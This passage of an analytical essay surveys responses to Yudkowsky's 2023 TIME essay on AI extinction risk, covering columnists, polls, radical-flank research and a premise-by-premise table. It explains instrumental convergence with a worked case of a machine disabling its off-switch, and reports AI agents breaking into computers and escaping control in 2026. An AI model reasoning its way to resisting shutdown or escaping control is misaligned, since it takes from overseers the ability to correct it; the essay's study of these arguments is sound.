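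The author also thought the threat unnecessary, because governments frightened enough of AI to risk nuclear war over it could instead cut off a country's chip supply or spend trillions on alignment research. The author added that a hostile AI could provoke a nuclear war by inventing evidence of a hidden GPU cluster in Russia.

Yudkowsky could reply that a joint declaration by all the great powers isn't the same as an ultimatum from one rival. But the post's author believed in the danger and still argued at length against the airstrike, which is a counterexample to the third step of the inference. A columnist who read the essay in TIME was unlikely to come across the post, though, because it was on a specialist forum.

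Mowshowitz would have left out the airstrike and nuclear sentences to avoid giving hostile readers "the wrong kinds of ammunition". He was less sure that Yudkowsky had been wrong to include them. The essay had reached the White House briefing room, and nobody could tell how much those sentences had contributed to that.

### Whether it happened

Using the essay against AI risk warnings in general did harm only if fewer people took AI risk seriously than would have without the essay. Nobody measured that, and the available evidence is indirect.

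Mowshowitz cited a poll from that spring in which 46 percent of Americans, and 60 percent of those under 30, were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. One poll can't show whether opinion had changed, and most of the respondents had probably never heard of Yudkowsky, but 46 percent is too many for the worry to have become a fringe opinion. In YouGov polling later in 2023, 83 percent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 82 percent wanted to slow AI down. Those results don't show that concern rose from 46 percent, because the questions were different and groups campaigning for limits on AI published the results.

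The extinction statement is better evidence of what elites thought. Two months after the essay, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a sentence ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the signatories' standing "demanded the attention of leaders around the world". *Let's Talk About AI X-Risk* quotes Senator Mitt Romney as saying that year that he was in the camp "more terrified about AI". People with reputations to protect plainly didn't think the essay had made AI risk too disreputable to discuss.

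The statement proposes no remedy, so critics could not quote a call for airstrikes from it, as they could from the essay. Either the essay did little damage to AI risk warnings in general, or the organizers had learned to leave such proposals out. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security center, CISAC, had to argue with the statement's content, and objected to the comparison with nuclear war.

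Social scientists have studied a related question, the "radical flank effect", which is how a movement's extreme wing affects support for its moderates. The extreme wing could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look mad.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with a total of 2,772 participants. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the description of the radical group presented with it. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, but a radical agenda didn't have this effect.

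That detail makes the result hard to apply to Yudkowsky, whose agenda was extreme but whose tactic was to write for a magazine. The essay therefore shouldn't have helped the pause letter much among readers who understood it. It may have helped more among those who wrongly thought he wanted private citizens to attack data centers.

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain invented newspaper articles about a protest over sustainable catering at a university, and gave 455 people in the United States invented articles about a campaign against fracking. The presence of radicals raised support for the moderates in Britain and lowered support for the radicals themselves in the United States, and neither effect is the damage that Perkins feared.

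Two more studies come closer to real politics. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week, and researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But greater awareness went with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with the movement, and with less support among those who didn't.

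The other study was an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults who weren't activists. A radical wing helped the moderate group, but only when the moderates openly distanced themselves from the radicals. The benefit disappeared if the moderates endorsed the radicals' actions.

These findings make a general collapse of support unlikely, and the Austrian result suggests that worried people who rejected the airstrike should have said so more loudly. But all four studies measured opinions of activists or of a policy, while the critics drew a conclusion about whether a factual claim is true. Someone can come to think better of the Future of Life Institute without changing their mind about superhuman AI.

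Yudkowsky's bluntness may even have earned him some credit. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* accuses people who want to slow AI down of being unable to explain how that would lead to better decisions. The "sole exception" it names is Yudkowsky's plan to wait until people have found a way to make themselves more intelligent. It criticizes the others for having no remedy, rather than blaming them for his.

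### The same threat in 2025

In March 2025, three better-connected authors wrote about attacking data centers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI will sabotage the rival's project, and that this threat should deter everyone from seeking such a lead. They called this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper describes escalating measures, from spying and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers.

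Their idea is harsher than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because he wanted a treaty first, while they would have states sabotage one another without any agreed rules. Yet the objections were mostly practical. Critics asked whether a government could tell in time that a rival was close, and whether sabotage would hold the rival back for long. The paper did not become a standard reason for dismissing everyone who worries about AI.

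On LessWrong, a reader who worked on policy in Washington couldn't see why Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes on data centers had counted as a gaffe, since American officials had already said openly that they might answer some cyberattacks with force. In Washington, this reader wrote, the gaffe would be to call something a major security threat and then rule out military action. Another reader thought Yudkowsky could have done better with a Washington audience, because he had said nothing about steps short of bombing, how to track chips, or how anyone would know that a country was cheating.

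The comparison can't show which difference mattered. The authors had more status and used the language of deterrence, and their paper came out two years later, when more officials took AI seriously. They also presented sabotage largely as something states would do anyway, which sounds less alarming than calling for it.

The discussion also contained the best evidence that the essay had done some harm, though to people in AI policy rather than to public opinion. One participant recalled people trying to convince him that mentioning military force was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, citing as proof that opponents had made fun of it on Twitter. He thought many of his colleagues privately accepted that force might sometimes be justified but avoided saying so. Another participant had worried in 2023 that the essay would look bad for "safety as a whole", but no longer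 did, because so many different people now had concerns about AI that none of them could speak for the rest. By September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, was relaunching its podcast with an episode on the subject. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) featured Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, arguing that the United States and China should stop superintelligence together. Some readers still judged the whole field by one sentence. A commenter on the newsletter of Human Progress, a site about the benefits of progress, complained of how quickly "some of its leading figures" had moved on to extraordinary measures, citing Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centers.

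## Columnists who took the essay seriously

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, devoted a column to the essay. Bloomberg Opinion ran it on 9 April 2023, and BusinessWorld reprinted the first half. Ferguson compared Yudkowsky's proposal with earlier attempts to control dangerous technology. He took the danger seriously but gave the remedy almost no chance. He did not mention airstrikes or nuclear war.

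Fearing that AI will cause extinction and supporting a worldwide ban are separate judgments. In the years after the essay, some columnists feared extinction but opposed a ban, while others wanted AI stopped for other reasons and found the talk of extinction silly.

### Ferguson on Yudkowsky

Ferguson writes that Yudkowsky is "not some random Cassandra", noting that he leads a research institute and has written about AI at length. Ferguson came across Yudkowsky's work while researching *Doom*, his own 2021 book about catastrophes. He recalls Yudkowsky's joke version of Moore's law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

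Yudkowsky's long record of writing about AI is a reason to listen to him, though not evidence that he's right. The Bloomberg column is more guarded than the line under its headline, which the blog post *Will AI Be The Death Of Me?* (2023) copied and which reads that the Cassandras "have a very good point". That line seems to allude to the Greek myth, in which Cassandra was right and nobody believed her.

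Ferguson quotes the essay on extinction, AI's indifference to people and humanity's "total loss", but he wrongly describes its proposal as a freeze on all AI research and development. Yudkowsky wanted to ban large training runs and cap computing power. Ferguson also praises DeepMind's AlphaFold, which worked out the structures of about 200 million proteins, as an example of AI that helps people. Yudkowsky had considered exempting AI trained only on biology, so the two men may disagree less about AlphaFold than the column suggests.

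Ferguson's other mistake matters more. He thinks the "only real difference" between the essay and the pause letter is that Yudkowsky doubts anyone can devise international regulations within six months. But Yudkowsky's doubt was mainly about engineering. He thought researchers might need decades to learn how to make superhuman AI safe (premise F), and a treaty would only give them the time. Ferguson, who knows a lot about diplomacy, treated this as a question of diplomacy.

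### The objection from arms control

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. Ferguson writes that governments later managed only to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, and eventually to shrink the superpowers' arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets continued their weapons program. Ferguson adds that hazardous biological research continues in China and elsewhere, and that it increasingly seems to have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic's origin is still disputed.

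He concludes that if AI is as dangerous as these weapons, a six-month pause is unlikely to achieve much, and that a complete freeze "has about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan".

This is a substantive answer to the essay, because Yudkowsky assumed with little argument that the major powers would agree. The history may count against Yudkowsky more than Ferguson realized. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a partial success, since nine countries have nuclear weapons today instead of dozens, and we have survived that so far. But if Yudkowsky is right, an AI trained in one forbidden data center could kill everybody, so a ban that worked only as well as the treaty wouldn't be good enough. The Soviet germ program is a worse precedent, because the Soviets signed the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated, and the convention had no inspectors to catch them.

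The comparison with the Baruch Plan is weaker in one respect, because the Soviets wanted a bomb for protection, whereas Yudkowsky thinks superhuman AI would kill whoever built it. A government that believed him would have no reason to build it. He wrote in the essay that such a large demand could succeed only if policymakers realized that "their own kids are going to die too". Whether a freeze is feasible therefore depends a good deal on whether governments can be frightened in time. No government doubted that nuclear weapons worked after Hiroshima, but Yudkowsky needs governments to believe in a disaster that hasn't happened yet, which is harder.

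Ferguson also leaves out how each plan would deal with cheating. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan, wanted punishments that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto, and the Soviets objected. Yudkowsky's equivalent was the airstrike. By omitting it, Ferguson avoids the misreporting found in other accounts of the essay, but he also judges the freeze without considering how it would be enforced. He could fairly reply that the threat of force made agreement less likely in 1946 and would do so again.

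He thought AI would be harder to control than the older weapons because companies do most of the work. "Good luck turning all that off," he wrote, after citing figures from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Private investment in AI came to $92 billion worldwide in 2022, more than half of it in the United States, and companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models, compared with three from universities.

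These figures support him less than he thinks. The $92 billion covers AI businesses of every kind, and a ban on large training runs would leave many of them unaffected. Thirty-five models aren't many to keep track of. A government can also order a company in its own territory to stop, which it can't do to a foreign army. The money does make a ban harder to pass, since companies with billions at stake will lobby against it.

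A small chance of success doesn't settle whether a freeze is worth attempting. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent and a campaign for a treaty has a 2 percent chance of preventing it. The campaign then lowers the risk by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average. But this assumes that a failed campaign does no harm. If it convinced one great power that another was about to cheat, and both sped up, it could easily raise the risk by more than a point.

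### How Ferguson's column ends

Ferguson is even more suspicious of AI's defenders. They "all seem to be quite heavily invested in AI", he writes, whereas he has "zero skin in this game", and most of them admit that machines smarter than people would carry some risk. His main example is his friend Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, who had published a book about AI, roughly half of it AI-generated. In Ferguson's summary, Hoffman asks people to trust companies like his because otherwise worse people will build the technology.

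The defenders' admission is more informative than their investments. If even the people who profit from AI agree it carries some risk, the dispute is about how large the risk is and what would be worth doing about it.

BusinessWorld's copy ends there with the words "To be continued". Ferguson's full column goes on to ask how dangerous language models are, and he first answers, "Superficially, not dangerous at all". He quotes the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who explains that ChatGPT just keeps working out which word should come next. But after reading a long report on what GPT-4 could do, Ferguson decided that "inhuman intelligence" was a better name than artificial intelligence, because people had designed it to sound like them even though it was unlike them underneath.

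Ferguson compares AI to the aliens in *The Dark Forest*, a novel by Liu Cixin in which aliens with superior technology invade the Earth. In the novel, civilizations can't trust each other, so each has to strike first. "In effect, we are building the aliens," Ferguson writes. Yudkowsky also compared AI to an alien civilization, but the AI he describes kills people because it doesn't care about them, while Liu's aliens attack because they fear us.

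Ferguson then suggests, not very seriously, that GPT-5 might learn from everything people have written about climate change that the solution is to get rid of people. This is a poor argument, because a program doesn't acquire the goal of solving a problem just by reading about it.

Near the end of his column, Ferguson says he thinks AI would destroy humanity by imitating us, driving people "individually insane and collectively into civil war". He mentions a Belgian father of two who killed himself after talking to a chatbot for weeks about climate change. He also quotes a colleague, Manny Rincon-Cruz, who says that language models don't manipulate atoms or bits but "manipulate us". Ferguson doubts that GPT-5 will "decide" to wipe out humanity. He thinks the danger is that people will use such models to tear each other apart, beginning with a flood of fake videos and recordings in the 2024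 American election.

Ferguson ends up fearing what people will do to each other with AI, while Yudkowsky feared what a machine would do by itself. Someone could reject most of the six premises and still agree with Ferguson's ending. Ferguson doesn't propose any remedies, but rules about faked recordings might help with the danger he describes and would do nothing about Yudkowsky's.

The journal Horizons reprinted Ferguson's column that summer. In the summer of 2026, he returned to the subject in The Free Press, asking whether AI would bring prosperity, a financial crash or a model that "runs amok". His worst case was a cyberwar that grows into World War III. He added that no earlier invention "had the potential to replace humans altogether".

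### Noonan's pause of several years

Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist and former speechwriter for Ronald Reagan, started from the pause letter in *A Six-Month AI Pause?* and thought its demands were too modest. "Pause it for a few years," she wrote that week, and suggested that governments "hold a World Congress" on AI. She doesn't name Yudkowsky's essay and may not have seen it before she wrote, since TIME had posted it only on the evening of Wednesday, 29 March.

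Noonan's case is mainly about the people in charge of AI and has little to do with the six premises. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who had just told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, but she gives this far less space. She writes that Facebook knew Instagram harmed some teenage girls and changed almost nothing. Google was accused of trying to keep an exposure of user data secret. Noonan considers the leaders of these companies "morally and ethically shallow" and asks why anyone would let them set the rules for AI.

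Noonan concludes that "AI will be as benign or malignant as its creators." Yudkowsky would disagree. He thinks nobody knows how to make a superhuman machine care about people, so even one built with the best intentions would kill us. If Noonan is right, better people or stricter supervision might be enough, but in Yudkowsky's view they would make little difference until somebody solved the technical problem.

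She also made a moral argument in a Journal piece, comparing the bitten apple in Apple's logo to the fruit in Eden. Christianity Today's *A.I. in the Garden of Eden* quotes the piece for use in sermons.

Ferguson's and Noonan's columns show that in the spring of 2023 a writer in two of the main US business publications could treat extinction as a real possibility, or ask for a pause several times longer than the letter's. The White House press corps had laughed at the prediction of extinction the day after the essay appeared. But neither columnist discussed what to do about a country that refused to stop. Noonan's World Congress has no means of enforcement, and Ferguson left out Yudkowsky's. Bombing a data center may not have been as respectable a subject as a long pause. Two columnists are a small sample, though, and both were established enough to write what they liked.

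The blogger Malcolm Pollack (2023) recommended the essay on 2 April. He summarized it as justifying any measures, including "military assault on other nations", which is broader than what Yudkowsky wrote. Pollack thinks warnings about the climate are hysterical, but he wrote that Yudkowsky probably knew as much about the essay's subject as anyone alive. He asked whether the essay was scaremongering or whether we should all be as worried as Yudkowsky, and left the question open.

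### Danger and remedy in reviews of the book

When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, some reviewers accepted more of its warning than of its plan. The reviewer for The Argument agreed that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but thought the book relied on unstated premises about why governments had to act now. The reviewer couldn't call those premises fatally flawed, but wished Yudkowsky and Soares had defended them.

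The computer scientist Scott Aaronson balked at the scenario in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in which an AI releases self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's surface within days. He suspected that practical obstacles would slow the machines down. Yet he thought a reader who accepted only a quarter of the book would still conclude that governments should be more cautious. He's right that the case for caution needs much less support than the case for a worldwide ban.

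### The columns of September 2026

By autumn 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers, newspapers and magazines were publishing many columns about extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and a few days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Most columnists were responding to these two men, not to the TIME essay. Dossier had mentioned the essay in April, but only to blame it for the attack on Altman's home.

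Jesse Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, written for The Dispatch at the end of September, explains the dispute to readers new to it. Singal introduces Yudkowsky as "the godfather of the 'doomer' camp", a former optimist who changed sides, and mentions the book's success. He also explains that a machine needn't hate people to kill them. The usual example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

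Singal accepts that the danger may be real and writes that he is "pretty worried", but he adds, "I don't know what the right policies are". His only confident prediction is that things will get much weirder. That gives a government little guidance, but he at least doesn't treat his worry as an argument for a particular policy.

Singal is more definite about which arguments are bad. The first he discusses is the "Weirdo Argument", that we can ignore people who worry about AI because they are odd. He agrees that they are odd, mentioning the polyamory and the sex parties in Berkeley, but says this has no bearing on whether they're right. He discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of these people.

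Singal criticizes a New York Times column by Cal Newport, a computer scientist. Newport argued that AI leaders talk about the apocalypse because people in the rationalist movement always talk that way, not because they have seen evidence the rest of us haven't. He contrasted them with calmer figures such as the Chinese government and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic about AI, and says the idea of deferring to the Chinese Communist Party baffles him.

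This answers Newport's examples but not all of his argument. Like the charge of cultism in 2023, his argument is a fair reason not to count frightened insiders as independent witnesses. Singal could reply that this applies only to their opinions, since anyone can examine what AI systems did that summer without trusting a rationalist.

Other writers who took the danger seriously wanted governments to act but stopped well short of Yudkowsky's plan. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* said readers should question a company's warnings when it is about to sell shares to the public, but such warnings "cannot be dismissed out of hand". In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Parmy Olson (2026) criticized Amodei for not going far enough. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about the pause letter.

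The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) comes closest of these to a reassessment, though of the writer's own views and not of Yudkowsky's essay. He had been frightened of AI early on but became more skeptical after GPT-4, because the models he used were "bad writers and bad thinkers". He changed his mind again in 2026, citing AI solutions to famous problems in mathematics, at least 20 felonies committed by AI systems that had escaped control, and companies that train models whose reasoning nobody can read. He wants voters and their representatives to take power away from the companies immediately, a much vaguer remedy than a ceiling on computing power.

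Noonan had barely changed her argument by October 2026. She accepts that AI may cause "widespread loss of life", giving the example of a hacked power grid that disrupts Chicago's electricity for months. But she still writes mainly about the people building AI, who she thinks want power and wealth and build it "because we can".

Writers on the left agreed more with Yudkowsky's proposed remedy than with his reasons for it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats AI as a source of catastrophic harm "whether or not" it drives us extinct. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* calls the extinction claims "laughable on their face" when applied to existing products, but argues that people should be free to refuse a technology altogether. It accuses frightened insiders of wanting everyone to accept AI as inevitable. It concedes that they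 may truly believe AI could kill everyone, but complains that they aren't pleading for humanity to stop all AI development and destroy the means of restarting it. That complaint doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who asked for very nearly that in 2023.

*Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a syndicated column in Hindustan Times that month, repeats Ferguson's objection more cheerfully. The columnist points out that deterring nuclear war "wasn't a one-day job" and expects the answer to AI to take time as well. The columnist also thinks a halt can't be achieved because AI is "out of the bag globally". Soon, people won't need $300,000 worth of hardware to run an advanced Chinese model and alter it as they like, and engineers are adapting some of the features to run on laptops and phones.

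But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Nobody can recall the models on people's hard drives, but governments might still stop companies from training stronger ones, as Yudkowsky proposed. The objection would be much stronger if someone released a dangerous model before a ban took effect. In citing nuclear history, the columnist also assumes that we'll have time to learn, as the superpowers did over several decades and some very close calls, but under Premise E we won't.

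## Whether the critics answered the technical premises

The Hindustan Times columnist's assumption that we'll have time to learn bears on one of the six premises. Most of the essay's critics in 2023 made no claim about any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz complained at the time that the reaction had mostly sidestepped the important questions. We can check this roughly by looking at how each writer handled each premise in some of the best-known responses.

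### Eight responses, premise by premise

The table uses four entries:

- *Argued against*: the writer gives at least one reason for thinking the premise false. A bad reason counts.
- *Dismissed*: the writer mocks or rejects the premise without giving a reason.
- *Accepted*: the writer agrees with the premise, or makes a claim that implies it.
- *Not mentioned*: the writer does none of these. Quoting the premise without comment belongs here.

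A writer who dismisses the risk of extinction without addressing a specific premise hasn't answered any of the six. Even good objections to the ban or the airstrike don't count as answers, because they concern the policy.

The sample is small and hand-picked. Seven of the eight pieces were chosen because they were prominent or are clear examples of misquotation, ridicule, the charge of violence or guilt by association, so the sample probably exaggerates how many critics ignored the premises. The eighth is Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a reply he posted on his blog in the week the essay appeared.

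| Writer | A: no clear warning | B: won't care about us | C: gets out of computers | D: total defeat | E: no second try | F: decades needed, no plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Solana, Pirate Wires | accepted | not mentioned | dismissed | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Cowen (passages Ferguson quotes) | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
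| Ferguson | not mentioned | accepted | accepted | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Andreessen | not mentioned | argued against | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Torres | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Dossier | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
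| Aaronson | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Forty-three of the 48 entries are "not mentioned". A few of the others are judgment calls. Ferguson gets "accepted" for B because he wrote that we are building aliens. But he also doubted that GPT-5 would "decide" to wipe out humanity, so "dismissed" would also be defensible. He gets "accepted" for C because he expected AI to do its damage by manipulating people, which is one way of acting outside a computer. Aaronson's row is empty because he doubted the story as a whole rather than any one step.

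Surprisingly, none of the eight writers addressed premises D, E or F. D was probably the easiest claim in the essay to challenge, because Yudkowsky supported it with little more than comparisons to a chess program and to prehistory, and a critic needs no technical knowledge to ask whether intelligence turns into power that easily. Only Andreessen argued against a premise. He rejected B because AI isn't alive and so, he argued, has no goals. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still plays as if it had the goal of winning.

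### Solana's row

Mike Solana agreed with more of the essay than his tone suggests, which makes his column a good test of the rules. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently advanced AI would be too intelligent to predict, and writes that we can't even conceive of what it might desire or do. Recording this as "accepted" is generous, because premise A is about not knowing when AI will pass human intelligence, and Solana is talking about not knowing what it will do afterward. Still, someone who can't predict a system's behavior will find it hard to say when the system becomes dangerous.

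The same concession brings Solana close to addressing B. If we can't conceive of what such a machine would want, we have no grounds for assuming either that it would want us alive or that it wouldn't. Solana could have used the second point against Yudkowsky, who claims to know that the default is indifference. He moved on to the airstrike instead, so B remains "not mentioned".

On C, Solana quotes the passage about emailing DNA sequences to laboratories and comments, "So, magic, basically, is what we're talking about." But laboratories that make DNA to order do exist. A good objection, which Solana doesn't make, would have been that it's doubtful a machine could design a working life form without years of trial and error in a lab.

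He does not address D or E, but comes close to addressing F. He wants the companies to be more open about their goals and long-term strategy, and suspects that "there's not a lot here". If he means that they have little strategy to disclose, he partly agrees with Yudkowsky that no laboratory has an adequate plan. But he never mentions plans for safety, so the entry is unchanged.

Solana asks for "real evidence of actual, impending, literal apocalypse" but doesn't say what would count. He accepts that nobody can predict such a machine, so he needed to explain what evidence he expects to see in time. He does report that Yudkowsky once told him in person that we would all be dying by 2027 or so, a prediction readers can check.

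### Whether Mowshowitz was right

Cowen's row is empty, but he endorsed a general complaint about arguments like the essay's. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a March 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker accuses people who fear AI extinction of laying out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Cowen calls this harsh but says his own view is "not far from" Pinker's.

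The complaint has some force, because small doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. If six independent premises each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent. Yudkowsky's six overlap, so the real figure would be higher. To defeat the essay this way, a critic would have to say which premises deserve a low probability and why.

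Judging by this sample, Mowshowitz was right about the premises. He was less right if the important questions include whether the plan would work, because Ferguson's history of arms control and VICE's worry about a war between nuclear powers are both serious objections to the policy. A columnist who thinks no treaty can succeed has some excuse for not working out whether one would be needed. Mowshowitz was also a sympathizer writing in the first days, before Ferguson and Andreessen had published anything on the essay.

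Prospect's 2026 column *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, written after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, defends leaving the technical details alone. It argues that the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not probabilities, because reporters assume that the people who build AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that a 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", she could answer only "Wow. Oh my god." This is a fair complaint about journalism, but the truth of the six premises doesn't depend on Hinton's authority or on whether anyone in Silicon Valley believes them.

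### What the essay left out of premise B

The critics could reply that Yudkowsky hardly argued for B, so they had little to answer. In a passage Futurism quoted, he wrote that surviving the creation of something much smarter than us would take preparation and new science, and probably AI systems not made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". But he left out the two ideas that people who share his view normally use to explain why an AI would kill us if we don't know how to make it care.

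The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. Shapira, in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, credits it to philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will". The second is instrumental convergence, the claim that gaining power helps achieve most goals, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for nearly anything.

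Orthogonality means that a machine's skill at planning doesn't determine its goal. Two machines could be equally good at planning even if one had the goal of growing as many tulips as possible on an island and the other had the goal of keeping the island free of them. Making the first machine cleverer would make it better at growing tulips, but wouldn't lead it to reject that goal as silly.

The two machines have opposite goals, but their plans require some of the same things, which is called instrumental convergence. The machine that plants bulbs needs land, water and money, and the one that digs them up needs weedkiller, fences and money. Both also need to stay switched on to do their work. Neither is hostile to the islanders, but the islanders could get in the way of both plans because they want the land for potatoes and can reach the switch.

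The machine gains by disabling the switch if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the islanders turn it off, *V* is what it would achieve by staying on, and *c* is what it would lose by disabling the switch, with *V* and *c* measured by the machine's own goal. If there is a 10 percent chance of losing a million tulips, and disabling the switch means giving up 1,000, then disabling it saves an average of 100,000 tulips for a loss of 1,000. The same calculation applies to the machine that aims to prevent tulips, with tulips prevented as the unit.

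The inequality also shows where the argument might fail. A machine whose only goal is to have exactly 100 tulips has a small *V*, so it has little to gain by disabling the switch. If it also has the goal of respecting the islanders' wishes, *c* is large because disabling the switch would conflict with that goal. *c* also depends on the machine's ability. A weak machine that tried to disable the switch would probably fail and be punished, so it behaves well, and engineers who test it learn little about what a stronger version would do. Yudkowsky used much the same reasoning to support E.

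Together, the two ideas don't establish B. Orthogonality implies only that an intelligent machine without any concern for people is possible. To justify "by default", Yudkowsky also needs to show that the usual training methods would miss the goals we want by enough to matter. Defenders sometimes distinguish a weak orthogonality thesis, on which an uncaring machine can exist, from a strong one, on which it would be no harder to build than a kind one. B requires something closer to the strong version.

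Shapira's guest Craig Kaplan has been building AI systems since the 1980s and puts the chance of doom at 10 percent. The two also argued about whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" AI whose goal is to conquer the universe. One power-seeking machine among many harmless ones is enough to cause the problem if the harmless ones can't survive next to it. If they can, instrumental convergence might hold for some machines without leading to anyone's death.

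A reader who had only the essay would have known none of this. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a 2022 thread on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers post, one reader was saddened that Pinker had been debating for years without knowing about instrumental convergence. Another asked for good, widely shared introductions to that idea and to orthogonality, and could name only Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos, adding that "you could easily miss him." About nine months later, Yudkowsky had a page in TIME and explained neither idea there. His one-day deadline partly excuses this. But the forum member's friend who couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone had read the essay correctly, as had any columnist who noticed the same gap.

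### Critics who went into the argument

Columnists in 2023 already had an example of a step-by-step critique. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski laid out the premises that Bostrom's argument needs before attacking it. Among other things, he disputed the step from intelligence to power, pointing out that Stephen Hawking could outthink his cat but couldn't have made it get into a carrier.

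Hawking would have struggled to get a cat into a carrier because he couldn't move. Most people manage it with their hands, treats and sometimes a sedative, which other intelligent people invented. The example is therefore better evidence that intelligence needs some way to act on the world, which is the subject of C, than that intelligence is useless once it has one. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a point-by-point answer, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

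Cegłowski opens with the atomic bomb story that Solana later used. Unlike Solana, he explains that the physicists at Los Alamos could rule out the bomb igniting the atmosphere because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

Scott Aaronson, who was spending that year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, answered the essay directly and said he was speaking only for himself. Most of his post is about the pause letter. He asks its signatories whether they would also have paused the printing press, why they chose six months, how anyone would know when to resume, and how people who had been calling GPT unimpressive could suddenly find it dangerous.

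Aaronson then answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that AI differs from the printing press because it could become to us what we are to orangutans. On this view, a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing, and training can resume when we understand AI well enough to explain mathematically why it won't do anything bad. GPT-4 is frightening because it is impressive. Aaronson called this position "intellectually consistent" and clearly found its logic stronger than the letter's.

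But he didn't accept it. He wrote that the story that begins with a GPT-5 training run and ends with the death of his children and everyone else's had "a few too many gaps". He could imagine how to complete it, but he could just as easily imagine a story in which GPT-5 helps save the world, and he couldn't see why the first was a thousand or a million times more likely.

A commenter named Pat replied that the first story doesn't have to be a thousand times likelier, and that even odds would be enough to justify Yudkowsky's plan. Pat is right about the arithmetic, since few people would accept a coin toss between salvation and extinction. Aaronson presumably meant that he found neither story very likely, and that GPT-5 would most likely do neither. That is reasonable, but he still needs a rough probability for the bad story. He also doesn't say whether the gaps are in B, C or D, each of which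 would need a different fix.

He added that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by such a model might persuade him to support a pause. Waiting for a tragedy before pausing would be sensible for most technologies, but it assumes that people will survive the first one, and premise E is that they won't.

Aaronson had already raised another objection a few weeks before the essay, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He had doubts about the orthogonality thesis. He suspected that in practice, at least among people, understanding and decency go together more often than the thesis would lead you to expect.

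A defender of B can answer that machines lack the long evolutionary history that people share. But language models learn from what people have written, so they might pick up some of our decency. I think this is a better objection to B than anything in the table, and Yudkowsky's essay doesn't address it.

In his Reason review of the 2025 book, Neil Chilson objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. He calls it a "linguistic sleight of hand" that builds the conclusion into the word. If being more intelligent means being better at steering the world, then a machine much more intelligent than people will by definition get its way, and the authors have assumed D without arguing for it.

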